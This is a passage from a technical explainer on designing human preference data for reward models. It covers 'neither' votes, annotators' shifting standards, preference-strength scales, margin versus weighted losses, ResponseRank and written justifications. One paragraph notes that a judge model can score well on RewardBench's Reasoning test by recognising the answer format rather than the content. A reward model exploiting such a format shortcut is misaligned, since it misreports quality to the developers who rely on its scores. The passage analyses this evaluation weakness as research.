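Rho and Lee tested this with a small model that continued film reviews, ideally in a positive tone. In place of annotators, they used a sentiment classifier that scored each continuation from −1 to 1, with "neither" fixed at 0. They added random noise to the scores for the two continuations and "neither", then recorded the highest as the choice. As the number of responses to choose from (N) rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model wrongly classified as acceptable rose from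 104 to 210. They then had the model write 16 responses, stop if the best one cleared a threshold, and otherwise write 16 more. They raised the threshold from 0.60 after 16 responses to 0.75 after 32, because the best of many noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate. This reduced the number of wrongly accepted responses to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

The simulated annotators followed the three-way model exactly, so the experiment can't show whether people do.

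Rho and Lee warn developers against rebalancing the labels when "neither" is rare. In the second row of the table, "neither" makes up 3.5% of answers before rounding. If a developer duplicates those labels until they make up a third of answers, both scores fall by 2.6. B drops from 2 to −0.6, so the reward model now scores an acceptable response as unacceptable.

### Whose standard?

A score of zero means "good enough" only if annotators apply roughly the same standard. Suppose half of them are strict, as in the first row, and half are lenient, as in the second. Together, 48% pick A, 17% pick B and 35% pick "neither", which gives A a fitted score of 0.3. That score implies A is barely acceptable, although the lenient half would accept it 95% of the time and the strict half only 27%.

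The standard can also vary between prompts. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about facts than about creative writing, and their model allows for this by measuring each response against the standard for its own prompt. This means the scores can't be used to compare quality across prompts. If a poem and a tax answer both score 1, they are equally far above their own standards, but the standard for the tax answer may be higher.

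Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It also rose when the same voter, identified by IP address, judged the same two models more than a month apart.

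In fourteen pairs with many early and late votes, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3% in about five months. If every other vote counts as an acceptance, the three-way model puts this down to a rise of 0.5 in the score of "neither", which is half the gap between A and B in the example. A response that cleared the bar by 0.3 at the start would miss it by the end. (The voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws, and the data can't separate the two.)

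A developer who pools "neither" labels from different years therefore mixes different standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons and using them to measure how the standards drift. They corrected the votes on each of eighteen models using only the monthly changes in other models' pairs, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Declining because the choice is hard

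The three-way model also assumes independence: the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Suppose annotators who see only response A accept it half the time, so it scores zero. Now add a reworded copy of A. The model predicts that rejections will fall from a half to a third, but someone who rejected A will presumably reject the copy too. If rejections stay at a half and the two responses share the rest equally, each gets a fitted score of ln(0.25/0.50), or −0.69, which makes a borderline response look clearly bad. Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation, but say that tasks with correlated alternatives need a richer model. RLHF may be such a task, because two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often quite similar.

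Consumer research suggests a bigger problem. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, found that people can become more likely to put off a decision when given more or better options. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked 190 marketing students to imagine shopping for products such as bookshelf speakers, with the option of not buying yet. Shown one attractive set of speakers, 38% declined to buy. Adding a second, equally attractive set raised this to about 49%, whereas independence predicts a fall to 23%. When the second set was clearly worse, 31% declined. Across four products, an equally good alternative raised refusals by 11 percentage points on average, and a worse one lowered them by 14.

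If annotators behave like these students, some will click "neither" when two good responses are hard to choose between, and training will wrongly lower both scores. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) lets the appeal of choosing none of the options depend on which options are offered. This would fit such behaviour better, but a score of zero would no longer represent the same standard for every pair.

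However, *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total, that cast doubt on this effect. Shoppers are also an imperfect guide to annotators, because a shopper who waits may find something better, while an annotator who declines to compare moves on to the next query.

People may decline to choose for reasons unrelated to the options. In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015) found in seven experiments that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, except when one option was clearly best. Annotators might likewise reject medical answers more readily than jokes of the same quality. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found that people in a hurry were less likely to put off difficult choices, so a tight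 deadline could lower the rejection rate even if the responses stayed the same.

### What datasets do with these answers

Wang and colleagues excluded every "neither response is valid" vote from their data. Fewer than 10% of their pairs had under three usable votes after these exclusions and skipped tasks, so the loss seems modest, but it includes some of the worst responses, which a reward model should learn to recognise. Excluding these votes can also hide disagreement. If two of five annotators call a pair invalid and the other three slightly prefer A, the training label is a slight preference for A.

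Arena-style sites keep "both are bad" votes but often count them as ties. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models by people's votes, follows the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in counting "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each side. This does little harm to the ranking. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu recomputed their ratings from decisive votes only, the new ratings correlated at 0.999 with the old ones.

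Merging ties with "both are bad" votes hides how often both models fail. In the same data, 18.7% of all votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so nearly half of the merged "draws" rejected both responses. Together they make up 35.7% of votes, which suggests that the draws Tang and colleagues studied, at 30 to 40% of votes, included both kinds. If so, those draws combined easy queries that both models answered well with hard ones that both got wrong. That may be why draws were noticeably more common only on the easiest queries.

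Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, keep the two answers apart. They trained language models to read a prompt and predict how well each of 130 chatbots would do on it, using up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes. To handle all four voting options, they extended the Rao-Kupper model with an imaginary "bad" chatbot that always scores zero. With the tie parameter θ at 2, their formula gives:

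| Scores of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 1% | 84% |
| 1 and 0 | 48% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| 4 and 3 | 57% | 15% | 26% | 1% |

The gap is 1 in every row, but weak pairs mostly get "both bad" votes and strong pairs get more ties. Frick and colleagues used these predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable of 34 chatbots, and the combined system ranked first on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. Every version they entered had the "both bad" term, so it's unclear how much those votes helped.

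Other projects use one label for both ties and uncertainty. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) had a language model compare stretches of simulated traffic and answer 0 if it was "not sure or there is no difference". They then dropped those pairs. This loses the information any true ties gave about the traffic, though the "not sure" answers gave none.

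### Responses that can't be compared

Two stretches of traffic can also be hard to compare, because one may let more cars through while the other produces less carbon. Dhar distinguishes indifference, where people don't care which option they get, from indecision, where they aren't ready to commit. One way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. If two responses to the tenant are tied, adding a useful template letter to one should make it the better response. But if the annotator can't weigh half a deposit against a landlord's goodwill, they probably still won't be able to choose after the letter is added.

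A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent two responses as incomparable. Suppose an annotator can't compare the plan to recover the deposit with the goodwill plan, whether or not the deposit plan includes the letter. If the model treats "can't compare" as a tie, both versions of the deposit plan must score the same as the goodwill plan, and therefore the same as each other, even though the letter improves the plan. It's safer to leave such pairs out of the loss and use them to find prompts where the chatbot should ask the user what matters most.

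Some of these pairs become comparable once annotators know which goal takes priority. Zhao and colleagues told their model to favour lower emissions as long as traffic flow barely worsened. The person who writes the instructions, rather than the annotator, then makes the value judgement.

### The easy way out

Annotators can use any of the four answers to avoid work, as they can with a tie button. The missing labels harm the dataset more than random gaps would, because people skip the hard cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 queries are about law, and annotators skip 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Legal queries fall from 20% of the dataset to 9.5%. A test set labelled by the same annotators will also have too few legal queries, so the reward model may look more accurate than it is.

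Annotators who don't know the law will guess if they are forced to answer. If they can skip queries, a supervisor can see which ones to send to a lawyer. Most of the bias from skipping comes from deleting the skipped queries instead of passing them to someone else.

Chatbot Arena also provides some evidence on whether people reject both responses to avoid close calls. If they did, more of the remaining decisive votes would be on easy comparisons, and the stronger model would win a larger share of them. In 2024, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 percentage points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed at about two thirds, with a margin of error of 2 points. The independence assumption also predicts a stable share when the standard rises. However, arena voters are volunteers who can leave whenever they like, and paid annotators with a quota have more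 reason to take shortcuts.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose asking annotators for a forced choice on every pair and, separately, whether each response is acceptable. Annotators then save no effort by calling both responses bad, because they still have to rank them. The second question also records whether B was acceptable when an annotator picks A, which the three-way vote doesn't. Even this form needs an "I'm not able to judge" button, since an annotator who doesn't know the law can't honestly answer either question.

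## Asking how much better one response is

Two annotators may both pick A for the tenant, one because they think B's advice to skip the rent is dangerous and the other because they find A a bit easier to follow. A form can record this difference by asking for preference strength, which is how much better the annotator says one response is, on an ordered scale such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

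### Strength, confidence and agreement

Strength differs from confidence, which is how sure the annotator is about the choice, and from agreement, which is how many annotators make the same choice. An annotator who half remembers a rule against withholding rent may think A is much better if the rule exists, but be unsure whether it does. If A is compared with a copy of itself that contains a typo, every annotator will pick A, but none will call it much better.

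The typo case is hard to handle in the Bradley-Terry model, where the reward gap represents how much annotators agree. A gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators would pick A, however mildly they prefer it. If they all pick the clean version, the best-fitting gap is infinite, although their strength labels suggest it should be tiny. Training that uses strength to set the gap therefore assumes that people state stronger preferences when more of them agree. That is probably true on average. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different.

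In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring the size of a preference as well as its direction, because decisions under uncertainty depend on both. Suppose a chatbot can give a vague answer worth 0, or a specific one that is right 95% of the time and otherwise does harm worth −10. The specific answer is the better bet only if being right is worth more than about 0.53. An annotator's preference for the correct specific answer over the vague one shows that being right is worth more than 0, but not whether it is worth more than 0.53.

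### Two scales

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Annotators picked a response and called it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label mixes strength of preference with confidence, since it covers both differences too small to matter and differences the annotator couldn't judge. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs.

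As Meta's chatbot improved, Meta sampled responses from the newer versions, and the label for the smallest difference became much more common while the label for the largest became rarer. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. A scale that works well on an early model may therefore end up with most comparisons getting the same label.

Wang and colleagues let annotators choose among three strengths of preference in each direction or the "neither" option described earlier, but not a tie. They coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the annotator preferred the first response. Three to five people judged each pair, after rating each response separately for helpfulness and four other qualities.

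Their guidelines define the steps mostly by the kind of fault:

| Label | When annotators should use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | Both responses follow the instructions and are equally correct, and the difference is minor or a matter of taste |
| Better | One is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | One is correct and the other isn't, or one follows the instructions and the other doesn't |

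By these rules, an annotator who knows that skipping the rent breaches the lease should call A much better, even if they don't feel strongly about it. The guidelines give annotators more discretion on readability, where a difference can get any of the three labels depending on whether it is minor, plain or major. They also tell annotators to prefer the shorter response when two are otherwise tied, so some "slightly better" labels reflect only a difference in length.

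The strength labels have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the responses' separate helpfulness ratings. Some of this is probably because annotators kept their labels in line with the ratings they had given moments earlier. But they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparison adds some information beyond the ratings.

### What the filtering removes

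Wang and colleagues reduced each pair's labels to one number by averaging the three most similar labels and rounding to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even these three labels spanned more than two points, then the 22% of the remainder that averaged out to zero. That left 7,118 of roughly 10,000 pairs.

They measured agreement with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" counts nine times as heavily as "slightly better" against "slightly worse". Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after they removed the zeros. This rise is weak evidence about the annotators, because the procedure removes disagreements before measuring agreement and would raise kappa even if everyone had answered at random.

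Some of the discarded labels are mistakes, but others are the most useful ones in the set. Suppose four annotators miss the rent problem and call B slightly better, while a fifth knows the law and calls A much better. The three most similar labels are all "B, slightly", so the pair enters the dataset with the wrong winner and no record of the fifth annotator's label. The second step drops pairs on which people hold strong, opposite views. The third drops close calls, including those where two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, so the model is never trained on pairs that people found nearly equal.

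The filtering helped on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one response counts as correct. Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 93.7 with the filtered data, 92.7 when they kept the pairs with a wide spread, and 92.3 when they also used every annotation. But RewardBench is a poor test of the filtering's drawbacks, because it doesn't include pairs on which both choices are reasonable.

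Filtering can also make strength look more informative than it is. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used HelpSteer3, a larger dataset from the same team at Nvidia, to test whether strong preferences predict another annotator's choice. They set aside one annotator's label, kept the pair only if the others agreed on a winner, and checked whether that annotator had picked the same response. The annotator had done so in 96.4% of 3,236 votes when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 votes when it was higher.

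A perfect record on nearly 4,000 human judgements is suspicious. If the team filtered HelpSteer3 by the same rule, keeping only pairs whose three labels were within two points of each other, the result is automatic. A pair labelled both 2 and −1 would have been removed before the test. So if either of the other two annotators chose "better" or "much better", the third had to be on the same side. The third could disagree only if both of the others chose "slightly better". With this filtering, the test can't show how well strength predicts agreement in unfiltered data.

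### A margin or a weight

The simplest way to use strength is to filter on it, as the Llama 3 team did when it trained only on pairs with a clear winner. Two other methods change the loss. Write Δ for the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, and m for the strength, from 1 to 3. Meta's method puts a margin inside the logistic function, and a method that Wang and colleagues introduced puts a weight outside it:

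$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin is the reward gap that the loss requires for a pair. The weight has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the dataset three times.

To see how the losses differ, one can calculate how hard each pushes the gap to widen, which is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. For the plain loss, this is σ(−Δ), or 0.27 at a gap of 1. With a margin of 3, the loss treats the gap of 1 as a shortfall of 2, so the push is σ(2), or 0.88. With a weight of 3, it is three times 0.27, or 0.81. The two methods look much alike at this point, but not elsewhere:

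| Reward gap for a "much better" pair | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 4, the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide distance. The weighted loss has almost stopped pushing by then, but the margin loss still pushes. When the model has the order badly wrong, the plain push is already close to its maximum of 1, so the margin adds very little to it, while the weight triples it.

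Margins and weights also lead to different score gaps when annotators disagree. With the 73-to-27 split from earlier, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If all 100 annotators say "much better", the weighted loss is lowest at the same gap, because every vote is multiplied by three. With a margin of 3, the best gap is 3.5, which in a Bradley-Terry model would mean that 97% prefer A. A margin therefore widens the gap even when annotators on both sides report equally strong preferences.

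Weights change the gap if the annotators on one side feel more strongly. If three annotators call B slightly better and one calls A much better, the weighted votes tie at three each and the best gap is zero. That is an improvement if the lone annotator spotted the rent problem, but someone who just likes the strongest label gets the same extra influence.

### What the comparisons found

Meta tried large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels, and small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. On "significantly better" pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1% with no margin to 80.4% with small margins and 80.7% with large ones. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. These gains are small, and the large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs.

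The margins also drove the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect, as expected from the calculation above. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. It normalised the scores before using them in reinforcement learning, which corrects their overall spread but can't bring back intermediate scores that the margin has pushed apart.

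Wang and colleagues compared all three losses on the same pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The first row of results is for reward models trained only on preferences, and the second is for reward models first trained to predict the helpfulness ratings. For the third row, they used each loss in DPO and tested the resulting chatbot on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares its answers with those of an older GPT-4.

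| Test | Plain | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, from scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| RewardBench, after training on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Arena Hard, DPO | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |

The weight did best on RewardBench both times. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get less weight. Their data offers some support. Annotators favoured the second response overall, and most of the imbalance was in the "slightly better" labels, 18.5% of pairs against 14.8% for the first response. (It's also possible that stronger models wrote more of the second responses.)

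They also argue that the margin's high loss on correctly ranked pairs may lead training away from correct predictions. That explanation isn't quite right, because the margin always pushes the gap in the direction the annotator chose. The more likely problem is that training keeps widening gaps that are already wide enough and does less to correct the pairs the network still gets wrong.

The weighted loss's 1.2-point lead when training from scratch is suggestive at best. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to pick which saved version of each model to report. The plain loss also did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so a higher one might have improved its score. On reasoning problems alone, the plain loss came first, with 97.9 against 96.0 for the weighted loss. With DPO, the differences on Arena Hard are far smaller than the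 margin of error of nearly 3 points, and all three chatbots scored below the model they started from.

These results are from 2024, when the best version of the weighted model led more than 140 reward models on RewardBench with a score of 94.1. Scores that high leave little room to separate models, and the later work by Kaufmann and colleagues uses the benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2. Reward models have also become standard judges of other models' answers. Khorasani and colleagues used one with only 8 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of Nvidia's. The 2024 ranking is out of date, but the comparison between losses is still useful because everything else was held equal.

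### Letting "slightly better" limit the gap

For a single comparison labelled "slightly better", the margin and weighted losses keep falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, just as the plain loss does. Both losses push the scores apart less strongly than they would for "much better", but neither uses the annotator's judgement that the responses are close in quality.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead fits strength labels by ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. One version assumes that the annotator perceives the reward gap with some random error, and that fixed cut-offs divide these impressions into labels. Suppose an impression between 0 and 1 counts as "A is slightly better", one between 1 and 2.5 as "better", and anything higher as "much better". If the errors are logistic and the true gap is 1, annotators choose "slightly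 better" 23% of the time, "better" 32% and "much better" 18%, and prefer B the other 27%. The loss for a "slightly better" label is lowest at a gap of 0.5 and rises on both sides, so training on that label can shrink a gap the model has exaggerated. The model can learn the cut-offs from the data, so nobody has to decide in advance that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better".

Another option is to turn the label into a share of a vote. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each label a value z between 0 and 1 and use

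$$\mathcal{L} = -z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is now A's score minus B's. A value of 1 gives the ordinary loss for a choice of A, and 0.5 gives the half weights that Christiano and colleagues used for ties in 2017. If "A is slightly better" has the value 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or 1.10.

### When finer scales provably help

Liu, Pan and colleagues' only assumption about the values is that the average label annotators give a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. They call this the wisdom of the crowd. For example, a form might offer "A", "B" and "tie" with values 1, 0 and 0.5. If 80% of people prefer A, the assumption holds when 60% of annotators choose "A" and 40% choose "tie", because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

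They prove from this that the annotators' choice of scale doesn't matter with unlimited data. The loss is linear in z, so only the average label counts, and every scale that meets the assumption has the same average. They also prove that with limited data, a finer scale does at least as well on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee that what a model learned from its training data will hold for new data.

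Extra response options can bring labels closer, on average, to the figure that training is meant to estimate, so fewer labels are needed. When 80% of annotators prefer A, a forced choice gives labels of 1 and 0 with a variance of 0.16. The three-way form above has the same average but a variance of 0.06. If the form also offers "slightly better" at 0.75, and 80% of annotators choose that while 20% choose 1, the average is unchanged and the variance falls to 0.01.

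The result about finer scales requires that the coarser labels can be produced by randomly rounding the finer ones. This is always possible when the coarser scale is a forced choice, so any scale that meets the assumption is at least as good as a forced choice by this measure. The result doesn't imply that a seven-step scale is always better than a five-step one.

Annotators can easily break the assumption, since nobody normally asks them to estimate what share of people would agree with them. In the typo case, everyone prefers the clean version but calls it "slightly better", so the average label is 0.75 when the true share is 1. People who avoid the ends of scales cause a similar error. If 95% of the population prefers A but all the annotators choose "slightly better", the fitted gap is 1.10 instead of 2.94. More labels won't correct these errors, because the average is wrong.

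Liu, Pan and colleagues propose defining "slightly better" in the guidelines to mean that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label the numerical meaning that the theory requires, but annotators would then have to predict other people's preferences instead of judging the two responses themselves. Researchers could test the assumption directly by collecting forced choices from one group and strength labels from another on the same pairs, then comparing the averages.

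Their experiments don't test it. They took 80,000 existing preference pairs and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the share of people who would prefer each response. They then generated labels on each scale so that the averages matched these estimates. The table shows the accuracy of two small models on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
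|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The estimated share itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

If the assumption holds, richer labels help, and most of the gain comes from adding just one option to the forced choice. This does not show whether people's own labels of preference strength help as much.

### Strength, agreement and response time as signals

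Kaufmann and colleagues compared three possible signs of a large reward gap in human data: the preference strength that annotators stated, agreement between annotators, and response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

Their method, ResponseRank, doesn't assign numbers to strengths. It takes several comparisons, puts them in order from strongest to weakest, and trains the reward model to give them gaps in the same order. For a strong preference with gap Δ₁ and a weak one with gap Δ₂, the probability of the correct order is

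$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. It keeps the gaps positive, so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. If the strong preference has a gap of 2 and the weak one a gap of 1, the probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the model swaps the two gaps, the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53, even though the chosen response still scores higher in both pairs. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

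They tested this on MultiPref, the dataset Zhang and colleagues used to study split votes, and counted each stated preference as either slight or clear. They trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2. Ranking by agreement improved on Bradley-Terry by 3.0 percentage points and matched its final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and ranking by response time did poorly.

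Agreement had the advantage of drawing on four people's judgements of a pair, whereas stated strength comes from one. Agreement is also what a Bradley-Terry gap represents, and it identifies labels that are likely to be wrong. Stated strength had only two levels, so many comparisons had nothing of a different strength to be ranked against. The response times included time spent on other questions, such as giving reasons for the choice, which may have obscured any signal. In simulations where the times did depend on the gap, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry.

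In a control experiment, even random rankings beat the standard Bradley-Terry model on new pairs from MultiPref, presumably because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2, so that benchmark is the fairer test of whether a signal contains real information.

### A learned scale for each prompt

The same stated strength may deserve more trust on some prompts than on others. When a request is vague, annotators may read it differently and their labels will be noisier. Khorasani and colleagues deal with this by dividing by a scale q that depends on the prompt x:

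$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - \tau m}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here Δ is the gap that DPO computes, m is the strength, and τ sets the overall size of the margins. Take a gap of 1 and a margin of 3. When q is 1, the push is 0.88, as before. When q is 2, the highest value they allow, it drops to 0.37, and when q is 0.5, the lowest, it rises to 1.96. The target gap is the same throughout, but the loss insists on it less for some prompts than for others. (They also tried dividing only the gap by q, which moves the target as well. Neither version was consistently better.)

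To learn q, they first split the prompts into five groups and train five trial models, each on four of the groups. They measure each pair's gap with the trial model that wasn't trained on its prompt. Then they fit a small network that predicts q from the prompt's content so that the gaps and margins match better. They freeze this network and train the final model. In the most successful version, they also divide each response's log probability ratio by its length.

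They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36,299 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and compared its answers with those of an ordinary DPO model on 800 new prompts. The judge was the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Uses strength labels | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | Yes | 54.8% |
| SimPO, an earlier method that also corrects for length | No | 58.9% |
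| Margins and length correction, with q fixed at 1 | Yes | 56.6% |
| Margins and length correction, with learned q | Yes | 65.3% |

The learned scale seems to matter. The full method also beat the version with q fixed at 1, winning 57.7% of direct comparisons. When GPT-4.1 judged each method's answers against GPT-4-Turbo's, the full method had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% with q fixed and 16.4% for DPO. Its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, so its advantage over DPO didn't come from writing more.

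The evidence that the strength labels themselves help is weaker. In the cleanest comparison, fixed margins scored less than 5 points above an even 50% against ordinary DPO, with a 95% interval from 51.4% to 58.2%. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the score was 50.6%, so the gain all but disappeared. SimPO, which ignores strength, still did better than fixed margins on the larger model. These figures all come from one training run per method, and no people judged the answers.

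It's also unclear what q measures. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt's scale can be worked out separately from its reward gaps only if the prompt has several comparisons whose margins don't fit a single set of scores. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts meet this condition. For the rest, q is an informed guess based on similar prompts. It may reflect noisy annotators, difficult tasks or errors in the trial models, and the researchers don't call it a measure of noise.

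### When people use the scale differently

The obvious objection to strength labels is that two annotators can see the same difference and one will call it "slightly better" while the other calls it "much better". Under the weighted loss, the annotator who favours strong labels then has three times the influence of the cautious one. Margins have the same problem, since they require a wider gap for the pairs that annotator judged.

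This problem comes from differences between annotators, so a separate scale for each prompt doesn't solve it. Detailed guidelines help more. Under Nvidia's rules, two annotators who agree that one answer is right and the other wrong should both choose "much better", whatever their temperaments. Guidelines work best for factual errors and least well for style, where annotators have to decide for themselves what counts as a major difference.

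ResponseRank avoids the problem more fully by ranking stated strengths only within one annotator's judgements. It makes no difference if someone never uses the top label, as long as their stronger labels go with larger differences. However, the method can't use comparisons of strength between annotators, even when they share a scale.

A compromise is to fit an ordinal regression with separate cut-offs for each annotator. MultiPref has about 40,000 judgements from its 227 crowdworkers, or 176 each on average, which should be enough to estimate a typical worker's cut-off between "slight" and "clear". This approach wouldn't work for a public site where most visitors vote once or twice.

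These corrections will achieve little if people disagree about the responses themselves. The modest result for stated strength in ResponseRank may reflect such disagreement, because the method had already removed differences between annotators' scales, although annotators have little room to differ in how they use a two-step scale. Nvidia's raw kappa of 0.489 doesn't settle the question, because it mixes disagreements about which response is better with disagreements about how much better it is. A developer could test for this by giving every annotator the same few dozen pairs. Separate cut-offs for each annotator will fix the problem if they put the pairs in the same order of strength but use different words, whereas no rescaling will fix it if their orders differ.

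## Asking annotators to say why

A justification is an annotator's written reason for a preference. Someone who picks A for the tenant might write, "B says to skip the rent, which could put the tenant in breach of the lease." Developers can train a reward model to write such reasons before it gives a verdict. They can also add the reason to the loss for the preference, or read the reasons to learn what their dataset rewards.

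### What a reason can rule out

Without a reason, the choice of A is consistent with many rules. A is four words shorter than B, mentions evidence and a court, sounds less combative, and doesn't tell anyone to break a lease. A reward model that learns "shorter is better" fits this label as well as one that learns some housing law. Suppose 16 rules are equally plausible and each new pair rules out half of those that remain. Narrowing them down to one rule then takes four choices, while the sentence about the lease comes close to identifying it on its own.

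If the more accurate response is also the longer one in nearly every pair, we can't tell from even thousands of choices which quality people wanted. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about length in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. Annotators may prefer a long response in one pair because it is thorough and a short one in another because it is concise, so the labels alone look contradictory.

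The reason helps only if training connects its words to the right feature of the responses. That has proved harder than collecting the reasons.

### A judge that imitates people's reasons

Wang and colleagues ran the main test with human justifications. Their annotators explained each choice in an average of about 100 words. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt and two responses, write a justification, and finish with a sentence naming the better response. They then removed parts of the training text and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

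| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and verdict, up to three annotators per pair | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Justification and verdict, one annotator per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| The bare choice, "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

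The bare choice scored about two points higher, although nearly half of the verdict sentences contain the word "because" and so include some reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can work out for itself why one response is better, and that this is more effective than relying on a person's explanation. They caution that they had only about 6,600 general-purpose tasks and gave annotators little guidance on how to write their explanations. More data, other subjects or more structured reasons could change the result.

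The scores by category support that caution. Reasoning, which covers maths and code, accounts for more than three quarters of the gap between the first and last rows. The dataset left out coding prompts, so models could learn little about code from its justifications. Chat-Hard, which tests whether models can tell great general answers from good ones, is closest to what the annotators did, and there the score was 2.2 points higher with the justifications.

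Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the Reasoning test's correct maths solutions put the answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it under an "Answer" heading. A model can therefore score well by recognising the format. This shortcut may be easier to use for a judge that gives only a verdict than for one that first has to write about the content.

The training method is another likely cause. The model learned by imitation, with a loss on every word, and the verdict is roughly one word in a hundred, so most of the training taught it to sound like an annotator. Justifications also tend to leave out the work behind them. The guidelines told annotators to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact, but someone who searches for ten minutes may write only that B "contains an error", which doesn't show the model how to find the error.

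Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1. The researchers credit this to more varied reasoning. The Chat-Hard score rose by 10.5 points, while the Reasoning score fell by 2.3. Each extra justification also came with another annotator's verdict, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the justifications themselves.

All four versions did worse than ordinary reward models, which scored between 91.5 and 93.7 when trained on the same comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging a pair in one step is harder, because the model has to assess each response and then compare them.

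### Judges that work out their own reasons

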